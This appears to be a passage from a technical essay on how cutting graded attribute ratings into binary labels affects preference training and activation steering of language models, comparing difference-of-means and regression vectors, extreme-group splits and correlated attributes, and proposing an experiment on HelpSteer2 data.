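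Developers often delete pairs whose two answers have nearly equal ratings, but Pang and colleagues kept them. They trained with DPO on the clearer pairs first, then used the 7,387 pairs with a rating difference below 0.5 for ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one. They report that this beat DPO on three benchmarks judged by language models. The rating difference is used only to choose the training method for each pair, so the rating scale doesn't need evenly spaced steps. However, the ratings came from language models, and human annotators' slight preferences may be noisier, so the best cut-off for them could be quite different.

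## What does the cut do to data for steering a model?

Developers also use attribute ratings to control a model's answers, for example to make them less verbose. One method is to compute a steering vector from rated answers and add it to the model's activations. Another is attribute-conditioned training, which trains the model on answers paired with their ratings so that a user can later request a particular level. SteerLM (Dong and colleagues, 2023) works this way, and NVIDIA built the original HelpSteer dataset for it. Attribute-conditioned training can use the grades directly, but developers usually compute steering vectors from two groups of answers, so they first have to cut graded data into two groups.

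### Averages of two groups, or a regression

The usual recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means, the average activation of the positive answers minus that of the negative ones. A developer who has grades can instead regress the activations on the grade. This means fitting a straight line to each component of the activation and collecting the slopes:

v = Σ(g − ḡ)a / Σ(g − ḡ)²,

where a is an answer's activation, g is its grade and ḡ is the average grade. The two recipes weight the answers differently. The difference of means gives every positive answer the same weight, while the regression weights each answer by its distance from the average grade, so a middling answer counts for almost nothing.

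Suppose activations a vary linearly with one attribute g, as a = μ + βg + noise, where g is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After a median split, g averages 0.798 among the positives and −0.798 among the negatives. As the sample grows, the difference of mean activations therefore approaches 1.596β, while the slope from regressing a on g approaches β. Both vectors point in the same direction, and the difference in length hardly matters because developers tune the steering strength.

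The split gives a noisier estimate, though. With n answers and noise of variance σ² in each component, the regression estimates β with variance σ²/n. The difference of means, divided by 1.596 to put it on the same scale, has variance σ²/(0.637n). A median split therefore uses 64% of the information, the same share as when a researcher splits a variable this way to study a correlation.

### Dropping the middle

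Two labels work better if the developer leaves out the middling answers. Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, worked out how much of a regression's efficiency remains when an analyst compares only the two ends of a scale. For a normal variable with a share f of the cases kept at each end, their result simplifies to

efficiency = 2h²/f,

where h is the height of the normal curve at the boundary. A median split (f = 0.5) gives 64%, the top and bottom 27% give 81%, and the top and bottom 10% give 62%. The best of these discards 46% of the answers and still beats the median split, which gives full weight to answers near the median that contain little information about the direction.

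Most of the remaining loss comes from replacing scores with labels, not from dropping the middle answers. A developer who keeps only the top and bottom 27% of answers but regresses on their exact scores retains about 95% of the information. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) likewise advises against reducing selected extreme cases to two labels.

In the letter Gelman published, McClelland objected that these efficiency figures are exact only when the predictor and the outcome are uncorrelated, because selecting extreme cases increases the variance of the outcome. His objection matters less for steering because, under the linear model, differences in g within a group move the group's average activation along β, which changes the steering vector's length but not its direction.

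Ratings from 0 to 4 are neither continuous nor normal, so the best groups depend on how common each grade is. The table uses the invented shares from the earlier comparison of two models (5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% for grades 0 to 4) and assumes that every step between grades moves the activations equally far:

| Positive grades | Negative grades | Information kept, using every answer in both groups | Information from 500 answers per group, relative to the first row |
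|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0, 1 and 2 | 72% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0, 1 and 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0 and 1 | 86% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 55% | 4.2 |

The first row is the rule that Nguyen and colleagues used, and they also drew 500 answers per group. With these shares, about 35% of the possible positive-negative pairs would consist of a 3 and a 2. HelpSteer has 37,120 rated answers, according to *ORBIT* (2026), so Nguyen and colleagues could probably have filled both groups with more extreme answers without paying for more annotation.

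That advantage exists only when the number of answers is fixed, for example because training on each one takes computing time. Preacher and colleagues stress that researchers who already have the full range of scores gain no power by discarding the middle ones. A regression on every rated answer would keep 100%.

### What extreme groups hide

Using only the extreme groups exaggerates standardized effects, which are measured relative to the spread of the data. If a score correlates at 0.30 with an outcome, the correlation among the top and bottom quarters alone is about 0.39. Preacher and colleagues therefore recommend using extreme groups only to find out whether a linear relationship exists, not to measure its strength.

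They also reject a common argument that middling scores are the least reliable. In their hypothetical 15-item test, reliability rises from 0.81 to 0.88 when a researcher drops the middle half of the people. But scores within the middle half have a reliability of 0.42, compared with 0.35 within either extreme. The overall figure rises mainly because the remaining people differ more from one another. A similar rise after a developer drops middling answers therefore doesn't show that those answers had unreliable ratings.

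More seriously for steering, the cut hides how activations change between the lowest and highest grades. Two averages always lie on a straight line, so a difference of means can't show whether the activations follow a curve. For example, answers graded 0 might differ from those graded 2 by being off-topic, while 2s and 4s differ in depth. The steering vector would then mix the two changes.

Grades make it possible to check whether a single direction can represent the whole scale. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) computes the average activation for each value on an ordered scale, then measures how many dimensions are needed to describe those averages. A developer could do the same with five helpfulness grades before relying on a single direction. Even if the averages fell on a straight line, individual answers might not lie close to it, a limitation stated in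 the paper.

### Correlated attributes

Keeping the grades doesn't solve the problem of correlated attributes if the developer analyzes one attribute at a time. Suppose helpfulness moves the activations along β₁, verbosity moves them along β₂, and the two ratings have a correlation of ρ. A regression on helpfulness alone approaches

β₁ + ρβ₂,

and the difference of means after a median split approaches 1.596 times the same vector. With ρ = 0.5, both "helpfulness" vectors contain half of the verbosity vector, so using either one would tend to make the answers longer.

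This mixing can do more damage than the noise from a cut. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. If a regression on a single, uncorrelated attribute gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the true direction, a median split of the same answers gives about 0.92. Four times as many answers would raise the median split's similarity to 0.98. But if β₁ and β₂ are perpendicular and equally long, the mixed vector has a similarity of only 0.89 to β₁, however many answers the developer collects.

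The remedy is to regress the activations on all the attributes at once, which works better with grades than with binary labels. If the regression includes complete verbosity scores, the helpfulness vector contains none of β₂. By the formula for residual confounding, the vector still contains 0.22β₂ if verbosity has only a median-split label, and about 0.07β₂ if it has five equally common grades.

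Nguyen and colleagues handle conflicts between attributes by penalizing steering vectors that overlap. Removing this penalty lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 61.9% to 59.7%, so the penalty seems useful. But it can't show which part of a shared direction belongs to which attribute. A helpfulness vector that contains some verbosity avoids the penalty as long as the verbosity vector points in a different direction.

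*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) matches each positive activation with the most similar negative one before subtracting, to cancel differences in context. This method needs no grades, but it could work badly on graded answers that have been split at a cut-off. The closest match for a positive answer that scored 3 may well be a negative answer that scored 2, so many pairs could differ very little in the attribute.

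*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) trains one nonlinear classifier on several attributes and steers with its gradient. This produced the requested combinations of tones or debating styles more strongly than averaging separate difference-of-means vectors did. The evidence comes mostly from another classifier of the same design, and a language-model judge agreed with that classifier in only 10 of 15 cases, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.15). The attributes are categories, such as tones, so the experiment doesn't test whether grades help.

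### Predicting a grade or changing it

Researchers often use a probe, a regression that predicts the grade from the activations rather than the activations from the grade. The probe's weights can also serve as a steering vector, but they may point in a different direction from the vector given by the other regression.

Suppose that helpfulness raises one component of the activation, while the topic of the prompt raises both that component and a second. The best prediction of helpfulness subtracts the second component to cancel out the topic, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). Steering with the probe would therefore lower the second component, but helpfulness only moves the activations along (1, 0). The difference of means and the regression of activations on grades both give (1, 0). *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Marks and Tegmark that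 difference-of-means directions affect a model's behavior more than other probing directions do.

Probes can use grades without assuming equal steps between them. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) fits ordinal regression probes to experts' ratings of summaries from 1 to 5, and *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) includes one for levels of language proficiency. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) tested models that process images and text. When the prompt described the scale, a linear probe recovered the order of the labels with a rank correlation of at least 0.756 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. With a neutral prompt, the correlation on one dataset was only 0.255 to 0.365. These studies suggest that models represent grades internally, but they don't show that graded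 labels produce better steering vectors.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered a model with vectors derived from graded scores. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then collected the model's activations as it answered other questions in character. For each of five traits, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and regressed the scores on those averages.

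When the model had to choose five of ten statements about itself, the best extraversion vector shifted the model's choices steadily from introverted to extraverted. The effect disappeared when the prompt described a character, and the vectors changed open-ended answers very little.

Graded scores may not be responsible for either result. Each trait has ten items rated from 1 to 5, which allows at most 41 different scores, so the regression has no more than 41 points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Infinitely many directions fit such data perfectly, and the vector depends on how the software chooses among them. The directions aren't arbitrary, since they did distinguish adjectives associated with each end of a trait. But Frising and Balcells compared them only with directions that didn't use the scores, not with a difference of means between high and low scorers.

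### Filtering examples by score

Many recent steering methods don't start from human ratings. *ORBIT* steers helpfulness, coherence and verbosity on HelpSteer questions, but it gets its steering directions from contrasting prompts rather than HelpSteer's ratings. Hundia and colleagues instruct a model once to show a behavior and once to show its opposite, and pair the two responses.

A model told to flatter the user doesn't always do so, so a developer can score the responses and discard the failures. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), as Frising and Balcells describe it, uses a language model to judge how strongly a response expresses a trait. If the developer keeps only high-scoring positives and low-scoring negatives, with a wide gap between the cut-offs, the two groups are extreme. Using the same cut-off for both gives an ordinary two-way split, except that responses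 that didn't follow their instructions are discarded.

A negative label can also mean either that an answer lacks a concept or that it opposes the concept. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) counts both kinds as negative samples, but a neutral answer and a hostile one would give different vectors for "friendliness". Hundia and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored steered answers, so for some behaviors they rescaled the judge's 0-to-10 scores to run from −5 to 5, which separated neutral answers from opposite ones.

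Cut-offs also affect how successful steering appears. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) uses a judge to score each response from 0 to 10 and counts a response as steered if it gets at least 5. The judge's instructions define 5 as "somewhat present", with weak or ambiguous evidence. A vector that moves every response from 4 to 5 would have a success rate of 100%, while one that moves half of them from 0 to 10 and leaves the rest at 0 would have a rate of 50%. The paper also reports average scores, which would reveal the difference if compared with the averages before steering.

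### Does better separation give better steering?

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that the separation between positive and negative activations predicted how well steering worked across 36 multiple-choice datasets, as we would expect if clear-cut examples make better vectors. Steering was also more reliable for behaviors where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions.

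The usual measure of separation is the discriminability index, d′. The researcher projects the training activations onto the line through the two group averages and computes

d′ = distance between the averages / typical standard deviation within a group.

Hundia and colleagues used d′ to choose which layer of a model to steer, testing five behaviors on three models. In multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the best layer's improvement, with 15 test runs instead of 110. In open-ended answers, the figure was 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens the activations came from.

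Predicting whether the model had followed the steering in individual answers was harder. In multiple-choice questions, an answer's position on the line predicted this almost perfectly for the three behaviors with a high d′ (roughly 5 to 10), but little better than chance for the two with a d′ of about 2. In open-ended answers, the predictions were inconsistent.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, across 50 behaviors, the distance between the average positive and negative activations didn't predict how strongly the steered outputs expressed the behavior. This result and the findings above can both be right, because the study used the raw distance, while d′ divides that distance by the spread within each group. The study also measured the final strength of the behavior, which may partly reflect how often the unsteered model shows it.

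Discarding middling answers raises d′ even if it doesn't improve the steering vector. Suppose an answer's position on the line has a correlation of 0.5 with its grade. For the same model and direction, a median split then gives a d′ of 0.87, while keeping only the top and bottom 27% gives 1.36. Preacher and colleagues warn about this inflation. Comparing layers within one dataset is still reasonable, because every layer uses the same groups. But a developer can't use a higher d′ to show that a stricter filter produced a better vector.

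### Grading the dose

A developer can also vary the strength of steering without training on graded labels, because the vector's direction can come from two-way data while the coefficient that scales it takes any value. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measures success by how steadily a model's preference for the target answer rises with that coefficient. The method of Nguyen and colleagues learns a separate strength for each token from good and bad labels. Its toxicity vector had an average strength of 0.61 on toxic text and 0.08 on neutral text.

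Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, tested graded steering strengths on a type of inference studied in linguistics. People usually take "some pets" to mean "not all pets", but they rarely take "warm" to mean "not hot". Cho took 121 such word pairs and computed a direction from the literal reading toward the "not all" or "not hot" kind of reading. One version steered every pair with the same strength, while the other used five strengths, from A (strongest) to E (weakest).

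Uniform steering made the "not all" reading more common but erased the differences between word pairs. Across four models, the rank correlation between the pairs' results before and after steering was −0.02 to 0.05 with uniform steering and 0.27 to 0.39 with graded steering. Cho concludes that the models represent these differences internally. But graded steering applied different strengths to different word pairs, which may have produced some of the order in the results. Shuffling the five strengths among the pairs would test this. Cho also measured how similar the altered activations were to those of each reading, without having the models generate text from them.

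Increasing the steering strength smoothly doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior will change smoothly. In Frising and Balcells's forced-choice test, the model's selections changed in jumps, at unevenly spaced strengths. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) provides a framework for testing how smoothly behavior changes, using both steering strengths and phrases such as "a little bit angry" and "very angry".

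*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared steering with numerical instructions such as "formality: 2/7". A language model rated the outputs on the same seven-point scale. On 29 of 35 dimensions, the rated intensity rose more steeply with the requested intensity under steering than under numerical instructions. A steeper slope means that outputs respond more strongly to the setting, but they may still be inaccurate at intermediate levels. If outputs scored 1 for the three lowest requests, 4 for the middle one and 7 for the three highest, the slope would be 1.29, whereas perfect control would give a slope of 1.

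### Training a model to produce a requested level

Attribute-conditioned training depends more directly on the grades. If a model is trained on answers rated from 0 to 4 for verbosity, a user can ask for a 2 and the training data will have included examples of it. If the developer first reduces the ratings to "verbose" and "concise", no label matches that request. The user could still enter a number between the two settings, but the model would have no training examples for it and might not respond sensibly.

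*One Model for All* (2026) makes the requested level part of the training goal. The user supplies a vector of preferences, and reward models score the outputs on each objective. Training must keep the squared difference between the average scores and the requested values below a limit. Exceeding the requested level therefore counts as an error, whereas a method that favors "good" answers would keep pushing the score up.

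Even so, a model can meet a target on average without producing intermediate outputs. A model asked for a verbosity of 2 could write half its answers at 0 and half at 4, and still average 2. Researchers need to report the distribution of grades at each requested level to show whether intermediate requests work. Such direct evidence is hard to find for models trained on HelpSteer's ratings.

### An experiment that would compare the labels

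There also appears to be no published experiment that compares graded and two-way labels for steering on the same answers. HelpSteer2, with its five graded attributes, would be suitable data. Researchers could draw the same number of answers for each method and compute helpfulness vectors from the following:

- answers scoring 3 or 4 against the rest
- answers scoring 4 against those scoring 0 or 1
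- a regression on the helpfulness grade
- a regression on all five attributes after cutting each one in two
- a regression on all five attributes with their full grades

They would use the same layer and tune each vector's strength on separate prompts. New annotators would then grade answers produced at several steering strengths on all five attributes, without knowing which method produced each answer. The main result would be how much helpfulness improves for a given change in verbosity and the other attributes. Grades at the middle strengths would show whether control is gradual. They would repeat the whole procedure with different samples of answers to measure how much the vectors vary by chance.

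As a further control, the researchers could test whether the detail discarded by the cut helps with steering by shuffling the grades among answers on the same side of the cut-off. 3s and 4s, for example, would be swapped with each other but not with lower scores. Each answer would keep its label, and the number of each grade would stay the same. If vectors from the real grades steered no better than vectors from the shuffled ones, the distinctions within each label would have contributed nothing.
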